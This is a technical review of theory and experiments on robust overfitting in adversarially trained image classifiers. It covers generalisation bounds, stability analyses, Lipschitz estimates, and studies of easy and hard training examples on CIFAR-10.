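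Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. An attacker can lower the margin y·(w·x) of such a classifier by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has Euclidean length at most W and the inputs have length at most B, a short calculation shows that the complexity of the attacked margins is at most

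WB/√n + εW√d/(2√n).

The first term is the bound without an attack. The second contains √d because a weight vector with ℓ2 norm W can have an ℓ1 norm as large as W√d. Yin and colleagues prove that an attack never lowers the complexity and that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless ‖w‖₁ is bounded. If ‖w‖₁ is at most W₁, the second term becomes εW₁/(2√n), which does not depend on d. They also find a dependence on dimension in neural networks, and suggest that limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights might improve robust generalisation.

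For CIFAR-10, the extra term adds only about 6% to the bound. A typical image has length about 14 after the average image is subtracted, while ε√d is 1.74 for ε = 8/255. The attack's effect on the margin may matter more, because bounds of this kind scale with W divided by the margin, and the attack shrinks every margin by ε‖w‖₁.

Deep networks are harder to analyse because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Several papers replaced the adversarial loss with a simpler surrogate. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that bounding the surrogate's complexity does not bound the robust gap. It also notes that even with methods that reduce overfitting, robust accuracy was around 80% on training data and 60% on test data, a gap of about 20 points.

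*Does Order Matter* avoids this difficulty by considering all functions with outputs between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The highest and lowest outputs that an attacker can reach from x are also L-Lipschitz functions of x, and the worst squared error is the larger of the errors at these two outputs. It follows that an ℓ2 attack at most doubles the Rademacher complexity of the loss, whatever its budget. However, in thousands of dimensions the class is so large that even its complexity without an attack gives a useless bound.

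None of these bounds contains the number of training steps, so a bound computed from the current weights can grow during training only if the norms grow relative to the margin.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and layer norms

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how precisely training has to set the weights. If one can add a lot of random noise to the weights without changing the predictions much, the training data have determined the weights only roughly, which leaves less room for overfitting. The bound compares two distributions over weights: a prior, fixed before anyone sees the data, and a distribution centred on the trained weights. Up to constants, the gap is at most

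√( (KL + ln(n/δ)) / n ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the prior. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each weight and a prior centred at zero, KL is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2s². The more noise the network tolerates, the smaller the bound.

An attack complicates the noise calculation because changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation, so the output at the attacked input may jump. An earlier bound by Farnia and co-authors (2018) avoided this problem by assuming that the loss gradient has at least some fixed size near every input. The bound goes to infinity as that minimum size goes to zero.

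In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) removed the assumption by tracking the worst margin within the budget instead of the output at a particular attacked input. When the weights change from w to w′, the worst margin changes by no more than the ordinary margin does at one of two inputs, the worst for w or the worst for w′. If clean inputs have length at most B, both of these inputs have length at most B + ε. The resulting bound is therefore the non-adversarial bound with B replaced by B + ε.

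Their Theorem 1 covers a network with D layers, at most H units per layer, ReLU activations and weight matrices A₁ to A_D. With high probability, its robust test error exceeds the share of training examples whose worst margin is at most κ by no more than order

√( [ (B + ε)² D² H ln(DH) Φ + ln(Dn/δ) ] / (κ²n) ),

with Φ = Π ‖Aⱼ‖² · Σ ( ‖Aⱼ‖_F² / ‖Aⱼ‖² ).

Here ‖Aⱼ‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which layer j can stretch a vector, and ‖Aⱼ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. ReLU activations never increase the distance between two points, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. The main part of the PAC-Bayes bound is proportional to this product divided by the margin κ. Any lower bound on L from a law of robustness is therefore also a lower bound on the product. But the product can be far larger than L, because the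 directions that one layer stretches most need not be the ones the next layer stretches most.

For ℓ∞ attacks, Xiao and colleagues measure B and ε in the ℓ∞ norm and multiply B + ε by √d. Colour values between 0 and 1 give B = 1, so ε = 8/255 raises the bound by 3% if the weights and margins stay the same.

They also computed the bound for real networks, using VGG-19 (a 19-layer convolutional network) with and without adversarial training. For standard training, the table shows the clean gap and its bound.

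| Dataset | Training | Measured gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

All six bounds exceed 1, the highest possible error rate, so they are uninformative. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, reducing the bound to 1 would take about 10²⁶ training images, assuming the weights and margins stayed the same.

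Despite its size, the bound ranks networks correctly within each dataset, since both the gap and the bound are larger for adversarial training, but it ranks them poorly across datasets. The clean gap on CIFAR-10 is about the same as the robust gap on MNIST, yet the bound on the CIFAR-10 gap is over 40,000 times larger. The standard network on CIFAR-100 has less than half the gap of the adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, but a bound almost six times as large.

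On CIFAR-10, the bound is about 45 times larger for adversarial training than for standard training. The budget accounts for almost none of this difference, so the rest must come from the weights and margins. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the larger layer norms of adversarially trained networks probably contribute to their larger gap. The measurements are compatible with this, but they compare finished networks from two training methods. Using the bound to study robust overfitting would require computing it at successive checkpoints of one run, and the theorem has no term for training time.

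Xiao and colleagues cite a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound by Mustafa and co-authors (2023), meaning one small enough to exclude some error rates. It applies to stochastic networks, whose weights are drawn at random, but not to ordinary networks with fixed weights.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this kind to design a training method. The usual proof treats the noise on different weights as independent. Jin and colleagues allow it to be correlated, and their bound depends on the correlation matrix of the weights. They add a penalty to adversarial training that keeps these correlations small, estimating them from the covariance of each layer's activations. Because the bound is billions of times too large, reducing it guarantees nothing about the gap, and only experiments can justify the penalty.

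### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds depend directly on the number of training steps because they describe the training procedure. The procedure is stable to within s if replacing one of the n training examples and retraining with the same random choices changes the expected loss on any example by at most s, for every dataset and replacement. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most s, because the replaced example becomes a test example for the retrained model.

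Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) applied this to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters on one randomly chosen example at a time. They assumed that the loss is convex in the parameters, that its gradient has length at most G, and that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters move. If the step size α is at most 1/β, a step in which both runs use the same example never moves their parameters further apart. The runs use different examples with probability 1/n per step, and each such step adds at most 2αG to the distance between them. After T steps the expected distance is therefore at most 2GαT/n, and the gap is at most 2G²αT/n. With α and T fixed, this bound approaches zero as n grows.

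Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, showed how the attack changes this argument. The adversarial loss is a maximum over perturbations, and the worst perturbation can jump when the parameters change slightly. Take the model f(x) = θx and a training example at x = 0 with label 1. The clean squared error is 1 for every θ. An attacker with budget ε picks −ε if θ is positive and +ε if θ is negative, which gives the adversarial loss

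(1 + ε|θ|)².

This function has a kink at θ = 0, where its slope jumps from −2ε to 2ε. If one run is just to the right of zero and the other just to the left, a step on this example moves them past each other and leaves them about 4αε apart.

In general, let M be the largest rate at which the parameter gradient changes as the input moves. The worst perturbed inputs for two parameter settings θ and θ′ both lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. Moving from one to the other changes the gradient by at most 2Mε, and therefore

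‖∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ + 2Mε,

where h is the adversarial loss. Xiao and colleagues call this approximate smoothness. In the example with the kink, M is 2 at θ = 0 and the jump is 4ε, so the extra term cannot be smaller in general.

A step on the same example can now push the two runs apart by up to 2αMε. Adding this up over T steps gives their Theorem 5.1 for adversarial training with a convex loss:

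gap ≤ 2GMεαT + 2G²αT/n.

If the step size varies, the sum of all step sizes replaces αT. The first term grows in proportion to the perturbation budget ε and the number of steps, and more training data does not reduce it. At ε = 0 this term disappears, leaving the bound for ordinary training.

To explain robust overfitting, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on how far training still is from the lowest adversarial training loss. This part falls as training goes on, roughly as r²/(αT), where r is the distance from the initial parameters to the best ones. The total first falls and then rises, with its minimum at

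T* = r / ( α √(2GMε + 2G²/n) ).

The minimum comes earlier for larger budgets, and stopping there corresponds to early stopping in practice. In theory, averaging the parameters over the course of training also helps, because it halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on the training error unchanged. This is at least consistent with the results of Liu, Yang et al., whose method blends parameters across epochs and nearly removes robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

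The bound matches the timing of robust overfitting less well. It grows with the sum of the step sizes, and Xiao and colleagues use the same schedule as Rice and colleagues, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. About 95% of the bound's growth therefore happens before the first cut. Robust test accuracy starts to fall at around epoch 100, just when the bound almost stops growing.

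To stay closer to the theory, they also trained with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The budgets for the two CIFAR sets were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 brightness steps. Robust test accuracy fell faster for larger budgets, as the bound suggests. The decline was close to linear in T for small budgets and closer to √T for large ones. The paper leaves this difference as an open question.

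An older bound, from Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), suggests one possible answer. It treats the adversarial loss as an arbitrary non-smooth function, so its extra term is of order G²α√T and does not contain ε. Both bounds hold for convex losses, so one can always use the smaller, which is the linear bound while T is below roughly (G/(2Mε))² and the square-root bound afterwards. After the switch, the best available bound no longer depends on ε. The switch comes earlier for larger ε, which matches the observed pattern, but the match may be a coincidence because these are only upper bounds.

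Xiao and colleagues prove an upper bound of order εT on the robust generalisation gap and a lower bound of order ε√T on the distance between the parameters of two runs. The lower bound comes from a specially constructed convex function, not from a neural network under attack. They say their results suggest that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between these two orders, but the theorems do not prove this, because the upper bound does not force accuracy to fall and the lower bound does not concern accuracy.

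Real networks also violate the convexity assumption. For non-convex losses, Theorem 5.3 gives a similar bound that is linear in T, but it requires step sizes that shrink at least as fast as 1/(βt), where t is the step number. Practical schedules instead keep the learning rate high for many epochs.

Xiao and colleagues compare the bound's trends with experiments, but not its value. To be useful, the value would have to be below 1. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps, and the step sizes in the schedule above, which starts at 0.1, sum to about 4,100. For ε = 8/255, the first term of the convex bound is then below 1 only if G times M is below roughly 0.004. G and M are maxima over all inputs and parameters, so such a small product is implausible for a deep network.

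Later papers adapt the stability argument to other settings. Zhang and colleagues, in the *PRBench* benchmark, apply it to cross-entropy. They replace 2Mε with 4Mε + 2G₀, where G₀ is an upper bound on how fast the class scores change as the parameters move, and M now refers to the gradient of the scores. Their bound is also linear in T, but the new term stays positive at ε = 0, so the bound no longer reduces to the one for ordinary training and cannot explain why the two kinds of training differ.

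None of these bounds includes the label variance σ². G, β and M are worst cases over every possible example, and uniform stability is a worst case over every possible dataset, so clean and noisy labels give the same bound. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the worst case with an average over datasets (on-average stability). Its bounds depend on the data distribution, grow with ε, and cover ordinary training when ε = 0. This approach is better suited to studying label noise, since the amount of noise is a property of the distribution.

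### Training dynamics

Other work analyses what gradient descent learns for particular kinds of data or networks. In their 2025 ICML paper on clean generalisation and robust overfitting, Li and Li examine why adversarially trained networks often do well on clean test images but badly on attacked ones. Their first explanation concerns how many parameters each kind of classifier needs.

A classifier that is accurate on clean images but easy to attack can be modified to have zero robust training error if training examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart. The modification adds a correction around each training example that keeps the output at the correct label everywhere within ε, and the separation ensures that these corrections do not conflict. A new image almost never lies close to a training example, so the classifier keeps its low clean error and high robust error on new images.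 Storing n training examples takes about nd extra parameters, where d is the input dimension. Li and Li prove that, in the worst case, a classifier needs exponentially many parameters in d to be robust on new images, even when a small network suffices for clean accuracy.

Their second answer is an analysis of how a two-layer convolutional network trains on images made of a signal patch and noise patches. The network goes through three phases and ends up memorising the training examples robustly, without learning the signal well enough to be robust on new images. This theory does predict that a robust gap opens during training. It does not need wrong labels, so label noise cannot be necessary for robust overfitting. It is unclear whether photographs resemble the patch model closely enough for the result to apply to them.

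Fu and Wang's 2024 kernel analysis covers very wide networks. In such a network each parameter moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the parameters. Training then resembles regression with a fixed function k(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the outputs at x and x′ respond to a change in the parameters. Fu and Wang extended this theory to adversarial training and found that, with squared error, very long training undoes the benefit of the attacks. The network approaches the one that ordinary training would have produced. If its output starts at zero, the limit is

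f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the training labels, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k(x) holds those between x and each training input. The budget ε does not appear in this limit and affects only the path towards it. Liu and colleagues proved something similar for linear logistic regression, where adversarial training eventually reaches the same decision boundary as ordinary training.

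This directly predicts robust overfitting, since the network later loses the robustness it gains early in training. For real networks the prediction is too strong, at least on the usual timescale. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust error was 51.4% after 200 epochs, whereas the standard network that Yang and colleagues tested had a robust error of 100.0% at a similar perturbation budget. Perhaps 200 epochs are too few to approach the limit, or networks of ordinary width leave the linear regime.

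### From fitting noise to the robust gap

For squared error, label noise guarantees a robust gap by a very short argument. No predictor has an expected loss below σ² on fresh data, and an attack can only raise the loss. Subtracting the adversarial training loss C gives

robust test loss − C ≥ σ² − C.

With 10% flipped labels and C = 0.10, the gap is at least 0.26 for every network and every budget, without any assumption about slope. The guaranteed gap grows as C falls, but that growth comes from the training loss, and the robust test loss may stay the same.

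*Does Order Matter* proves a version that starts from the clean training loss instead. Suppose this loss is at most σ² − τ, so that τ now measures how far the clean loss lies below the noise level. An ℓ2 attack moves the output of an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lε, so the perturbed training loss is at most (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)². Lemma 1 and its corollary therefore give

gap ≥ σ² − (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)².

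For σ² = 0.36 and a clean training loss of 0.10, this is positive only if Lε is below 0.28. The guarantee is weaker for a steeper function, because its loss on the perturbed training examples may already be high. For an adversarially trained network, we can measure C and use the first inequality.

The paper then combines this lower bound on the gap with the upper bound from Rademacher complexity. A class of functions with a small L has limited complexity, so it cannot have a large gap. A model that fits noise must have a gap, so its L must be large enough to allow that gap. For the class of all L-Lipschitz functions, the paper derives a required L of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu and colleagues found.

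Next, it looks only at models whose squared robust loss averages at most v on fresh data. In at least three dimensions, with high probability, every such model with clean training loss at most σ² − τ satisfies

L ≥ Δ / ( 2ε√(σ² − τ) + 2c·s·n^(−1/d) + ε√Δ ),

with Δ = τ − 2c·n^(−1/d) − 2c√(v/n) − 4√( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ),

provided Δ is positive. Here s is the diameter of the input region and c depends only on d. At ε = 0 this bound grows like n^(1/d). For a fixed positive ε it levels off as n grows. The sharper form in the paper tends to (σ − √(σ² − τ))/ε, which is about 2.3 for σ² = 0.36, a clean training loss of 0.10 and ε = 0.125. The paper concludes that the order of the required L changes with the budget. It suggests that perturbations make no visible difference in the huge class of all Lipschitz functions, but do so among the functions that training might reach.

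This conclusion does not follow, because the bound for zero budget applies to the same models. The condition on the clean training loss does not contain ε. The condition on the robust loss does, but the robust loss is never smaller than the clean loss. If the squared robust loss averages at most v, so does the squared clean loss. Every model that meets the conditions for a positive budget therefore also meets them for ε = 0, with the same v and the same Δ. The bound for ε = 0 is

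L ≥ Δ / ( 2c·s·n^(−1/d) ),

which is larger, since it has the same numerator and a smaller denominator. So the required L is still of order n^(1/d) for every budget, and the dependence on ε comes from the method of proof. Lemma 1 allows the perturbed training loss to exceed the clean loss by an amount that grows with Lε, and this allowance weakens the result as ε increases. Taken at face value, the budget-dependent bound would also have an odd meaning: a larger budget would require a less steep function.

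A more suitable assumption for adversarial training is that the adversarial training loss C is at most σ² − τ. The gap is then at least τ by the first inequality, with no Lε term. The clean training loss is also at most σ² − τ, so the zero-budget bound still applies. This repairs the argument, but the bound on L does not grow with the budget. Any such growth would have to come from the model's behaviour between training examples, as in the argument about two nearby examples with opposite labels.

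For images, the bound is vacuous at any budget. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.996. Even if c were 1, 2c·n^(−1/d) would be about 2, while τ cannot exceed 1, so Δ would be negative and the theorem would give no bound on L.

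## Experiments with easy and hard training examples

The bounds on the robust generalisation gap are far too loose to explain robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, so evidence about its causes has to come from experiments. Liu and colleagues ran a series of experiments to accompany their Lipschitz lower bound. They ranked the training images by difficulty and tested whether robust overfitting depends on which images a network trains on.

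### Ranking examples by difficulty

Liu and colleagues record each training example's loss under attack in every epoch and average it over the run. The difficulty d(x) of an example is the percentile of this average within the training set:

d(x) = P( x̃ has a lower average loss than x ) + ½ P( x̃ has the same average loss ),

where x̃ is a random training example. The hardest examples have values near 1 and the easiest have values near 0. An image whose average loss exceeds that of 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has a difficulty of 0.9. Some of the paper's figures use the opposite direction, with values near 1 for the easiest images. Here 1 always means hardest.

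The ranking is fairly stable. Training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs instead of 100 moved the average image by 0.023 on this scale, and switching to a much larger 34-layer WideResNet moved it by about 0.03. Two unrelated rankings would differ by a third on average, although the paper gives 0.375. The type of attack has a larger effect. Ranking the images by their loss without an attack instead of under PGD moved the average image by 0.17, so an image can be hard under attack and fairly easy otherwise.

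Within a class, the easiest images look very similar to one another, while the hardest are more varied and often ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The difficulty measure therefore cannot separate label noise from other reasons for a high loss.

### Training on subsets

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the easiest 10,000, a random 10,000 or the hardest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 images per class and an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255. They measured robust error on the whole test set.

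With randomly chosen training images, robust test error rose late in training, as usual, but it did not rise with the easiest images. With the hardest images, the network fitted much of its training set but performed little better than chance on test images. Training for 600 epochs, lowering the learning rate or changing the optimiser did not help. The pattern was the same with 20,000 SVHN images.

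Training on the hardest images produces a larger robust generalisation gap, which Liu and colleagues describe as more severe overfitting. But a network that never gets far above chance has little accuracy to lose late in training, so the clearest evidence about robust overfitting comes from comparing the random images with the easiest ones.

The hardest images can still be useful for training. Networks trained on them without an attack, or with a weak attack that takes a single gradient step, reached reasonable test accuracy and did not overfit severely. This comparison is flawed because Liu and colleagues ranked the images separately for each type of training, so the 10,000 hardest images under PGD are not the same as the 10,000 hardest without an attack.

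Wrong labels alone probably do not explain the failure on the hardest images. Even if 1% of CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong and all the mislabelled images were among the hardest 10,000, only 5% of that subset would be mislabelled. The unusual appearance of the hardest images probably matters too, because a network that sees only odd pictures of trucks may not learn what ordinary trucks look like. The easy subset has an advantage here because its images resemble many test images.

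A second experiment started with the 10,000 easiest images and added harder ones in steps of 10,000 until the training set was complete. More data improved the best robust test accuracy, but networks trained on the larger sets needed early stopping to keep the benefit. Removing all the hard images would therefore discard useful information.

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues divided the whole training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's average loss. The easiest group's loss fell quickly at first. Late in training, the harder groups' loss fell fastest while robust test error rose. The activations in the network's last hidden layer also grew larger first for easy images and later for hard ones.

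Part of this pattern follows from defining difficulty by average loss over training, since an image whose loss falls late has a higher average and so counts as hard. The definition does not explain why test error rises as the loss on hard images falls, but the timing alone does not show that fitting those images causes the rise. The tenfold drop in learning rate at epoch 100 could both speed up the fitting of hard images and harm robustness in some other way.

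### Estimates of the Lipschitz constant

To test their theorem, Liu and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants of networks trained on the three kinds of subset. The values in the table are upper estimates, in units of 10,000.

| Budget ε | Easiest 10,000 | Random 10,000 | Hardest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 5.91 | 28.98 | 72.42 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.06 | 79.96 | 117.60 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.54 | 93.63 | 567.24 |
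| ℓ2, 0.50 | 3.34 | 30.01 | 60.62 |
| ℓ2, 0.75 | 3.67 | 31.28 | 80.06 |
| ℓ2, 1.00 | 3.91 | 39.34 | 77.55 |

At ε = 8/255, the estimate is 39 times larger for the hardest images than for the easiest. The estimates mostly rise with the budget, but for the hardest images under ℓ2 attacks, the estimate falls slightly between ε = 0.75 and ε = 1. The paper gives standard deviations below 1 for these two values, but they come from repeating the estimate and do not measure how much separately trained networks would differ. The fall and some of the smaller increases may therefore be due to chance.

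The method comes from *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), which proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. The paper's algorithm, AutoLip, computes an upper bound instead. For a plain chain of layers with ReLU activations, this bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which also appears in the PAC-Bayes bounds. Where two branches of a network join, as in a ResNet, AutoLip adds their bounds.

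To find a layer's spectral norm, the algorithm starts with a random vector, applies the layer and then its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats these steps. The vector turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. Standard deep-learning software can do this for convolutions without writing out the layer's enormous matrix.

The product is usually too large because the direction one layer stretches most rarely lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, and the ReLU between them can change the alignment only by setting some coordinates to zero. A second algorithm, SeqLip, uses this fact by searching for the worst pattern of zeros between each pair of neighbouring layers. If each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, SeqLip divides the bound by about π for every ReLU between layers.

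Scaman and Virmaux tested both algorithms on small networks with only two inputs, where a grid search closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | AutoLip | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, AutoLip's estimate is about 1,100 times too large and SeqLip's is about 140 times too large. Comparisons between networks can also be wrong. From five layers to seven, AutoLip's estimate more than doubles, while the constant found by grid search falls slightly. Such errors could be even larger for an 18-layer ResNet, so the estimated ratio of 39 between hard and easy data may be very different from the true ratio.

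Besides being loose, the measurement is an upper bound on L, whereas Theorem 7 of Liu and colleagues gives a lower bound. An upper bound can refute a lower bound by falling below it, but it cannot confirm that L has risen. For example, if L is at least 1 and at most 5 million, it could be 2 both before and after training. A better test would search for the steepest slope between actual inputs, because any slope it finds is a lower bound on L.

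The theorem also has limited use for subsets of this size. At 95% confidence, it requires nγ² to be above about 8,970, where γ measures how far the training loss is below the noise level. With n = 10,000, γ would have to exceed 0.947. For labels of ±1, that means flipping at least 38% of the labels and then fitting the full set almost perfectly.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the estimates over the course of training, at ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and ε = 1 for ℓ2 attacks. For the whole training set, the estimate starts close to the one for easy images and ends close to the one for hard images, which fits their Corollary 8 on mixtures of easy and hard data. However, the estimate also rises for the network trained on the easiest images, even though that network's robust test error does not, so a growing estimate is not enough to produce robust overfitting. Some of the growth may come only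 from larger class scores, which raise the estimate without changing any prediction.

### Robust overfitting at small and large budgets

Robust overfitting depends strongly on the perturbation budget. In the subset experiments, the late decline for random and hard images grew progressively worse as the ℓ∞ budget rose from 2/255 to 6/255, and it also worsened when the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 1. The trend reverses beyond the usual budget of 8/255. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets and measured robust accuracy and class attribution similarity, their measure of how much a network relies on features shared between classes.

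| Budget ε | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Drop (points) | Similarity, best checkpoint | Similarity, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

Robust overfitting becomes milder in absolute terms, but the drop hardly changes as a share of the best accuracy (11%, 12% and 10%). Much of the improvement may therefore occur because the network has less robustness to lose. In the extreme case, training fails and produces a constant classifier, which has no robustness to lose.

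Wei and colleagues compute the similarity from the last layer. For each class, they record how much each feature contributes to that class's score on attacked test images. They then calculate the cosine similarity of these contributions for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. On their account, the network drops shared features late in training because they also raise the score of the wrong class. With a very large budget, it learns fewer shared features to begin with, so it has fewer to drop.

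They support this account with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two classes. A feature that is present has mean 1 and standard deviation s. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to each shared one. Its margin over a rival class depends on its own feature and on the feature it shares with the third class. The strongest rival is the one for which that shared value is smaller, and the smaller of two such values averages 1 − s/√π. An ℓ∞ attack can take 2ε from each term, so the average margin over the strongest rival is

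w₁(1 − 2ε) + w₂(1 − s/√π − 2ε).

Maximizing this average with a penalty on large weights makes w₂ zero once ε exceeds (1 − s/√π)/2. For s = 0.5 the threshold is 0.36, while the class's own feature stays useful up to 0.5. Wei and colleagues also prove that giving the shared features some weight, up to w₁, always raises the probability of a correct answer under attack. Training drops these features because it maximizes the average margin, not the share of correct answers.

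This explains how minimising a loss can remove useful features, but not why robust test accuracy first rises and then falls, because the model describes only the end of training on unlimited data. Measurements on real networks show that shared features disappear as accuracy falls, but not which change causes the other. The account is compatible with the finding about hard examples, since fitting an unusual image may require features that few other images share.

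Results at small budgets conflict with the simplest version of the label-noise account, in which a close fit to noisy labels is enough to cause robust overfitting. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each at its own budget. At small budgets, most training examples ended with a small loss, yet robust test accuracy did not decline. These networks fitted their labels more closely than those trained at larger budgets, so under the simplest account they should have had the worst robust overfitting. The budget must also matter in another way, perhaps because an attacker with a larger budget can reach more of the regions that memorised examples have distorted.

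### Do examples with small loss cause robust overfitting?

Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to training examples with a small loss, which sounds like the opposite of the conclusion about hard examples.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained at ε = 8/255, with examples removed according to their loss. Robust overfitting still occurred when examples with a large loss were dropped at about epoch 100, before it normally starts. It disappeared when training ignored examples with a small loss from the beginning. Most of this effect came from examples whose loss became small after the learning rate fell at epoch 100, rather than those whose loss was already small.

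To classify a training example, Liu and colleagues average its loss over the whole run, while Yu and colleagues use its current loss. Suppose an ambiguous image has a loss of 3 until epoch 100 and 0.2 by epoch 150. Its average loss can be high enough to make it a hard example under the first definition, but after epoch 150 it is also a small-loss example under the second. Both papers therefore find harm when the model fits examples late in training that it had not fitted before.

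Ignoring every example once its loss is small prevents the network from fitting any example very closely, whether easy or hard. Dropping the examples with the largest loss at epoch 100 leaves many of medium difficulty, which the network can still fit. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they added harder images to the 10,000 easiest, early stopping became necessary well before the training set was complete. Robust overfitting does not seem to depend only on a few extreme images.

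Yu and colleagues argue that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some examples, and that training on these weakened examples does harm. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the harm to the examples' difficulty. Two training runs could help separate these explanations. From epoch 100 onward, one run would exclude newly fitted examples with a high average loss, and the other would exclude newly fitted examples with a low average loss. If difficulty causes the harm, excluding the high-loss examples should reduce robust overfitting much more.

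As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose keeping losses from becoming too small. For CIFAR-10, they set a minimum of 1.5, a cross-entropy at which the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%. One version of the method perturbs the network's weights to raise the loss of examples below the minimum. With this version, the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell by 0.38 points between the best checkpoint and the last, compared with 5.91 points for plain adversarial training.

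This version probably keeps the training loss above the noise level. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) repeated the method and found that after 200 epochs the correct class had an average probability of about 0.4 on the training data. The average cross-entropy was therefore at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Even if 10% of the labels were wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, the noise level in cross-entropy would be only about 0.54. Robust overfitting almost disappeared in this network, whose training loss stayed above that level.

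The label-noise account predicts this result, but the same result would be expected if close fitting were harmful for any other reason. The minimum loss is so high that it stops the model from memorising correct labels as well as wrong ones.

### Weighting examples and smoothing weights

If fitting hard examples causes robust overfitting, giving them less weight in training should make the network more robust. Liu and colleagues tried this by weighting each example by the probability that the network gives its correct class under attack. They used these weights in fast adversarial training, which saves time by reusing each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next, and in fine-tuning on extra images. The next table shows how several methods affect AutoAttack accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first two comparisons come from Liu and colleagues, the third from Yu and colleagues,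 and the others from Jin and colleagues, who took some baseline scores from earlier papers.

| Change to training | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on hard examples, fast training | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.48% | 46.15% |
| Less weight on hard examples, fine-tuning with extra data | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.49% | 56.41% |
| Weight perturbation for examples with small loss (best checkpoints) | ResNet-18 | 47.99% | 50.70% |
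| Weight perturbation for all examples, added to TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| S2O, added to TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| S2O, added to TRADES with weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.2% | 55.9% |

Reducing the weight of hard examples improved results by 1 to 2 points. In the fast-training experiment, it also narrowed the gap between robust training and test error. The gains support Liu and colleagues' account but are modest.

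A method from 2021 does the reverse and gives more weight to examples that PGD can defeat in only a few steps. Other researchers later broke it with attacks designed for it, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence against fitting hard examples. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because giving more weight to easy examples can fail in the same way. In a second version of their method, Yu and colleagues multiplied the loss of each example below the minimum until it reached 1.5. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.9% against PGD but only 28.1% against AutoAttack. They attribute the difference to scaling the loss, which makes a network vulnerable to attacks that rescale its class scores. Unequal weights can evidently make a network look robust when tested with PGD without making it robust, whichever examples receive the larger weights.

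Instance-adaptive training, an older method, changes each image's attack budget instead of its weight. Every image starts with the usual ε. After each epoch, its budget rises by 1.9/255 if the network withstands the larger attack and falls by the same amount if the network fails against the current one. Liu and colleagues found that hard images end up with small budgets and easy images with large ones, and that robust test error rises little late in training. This success cannot help decide between the two explanations, because both predict it. The method makes hard examples easier to fit, as Liu and colleagues would recommend, and strengthens the attack on examples with a small loss, as Yu and colleagues would recommend.

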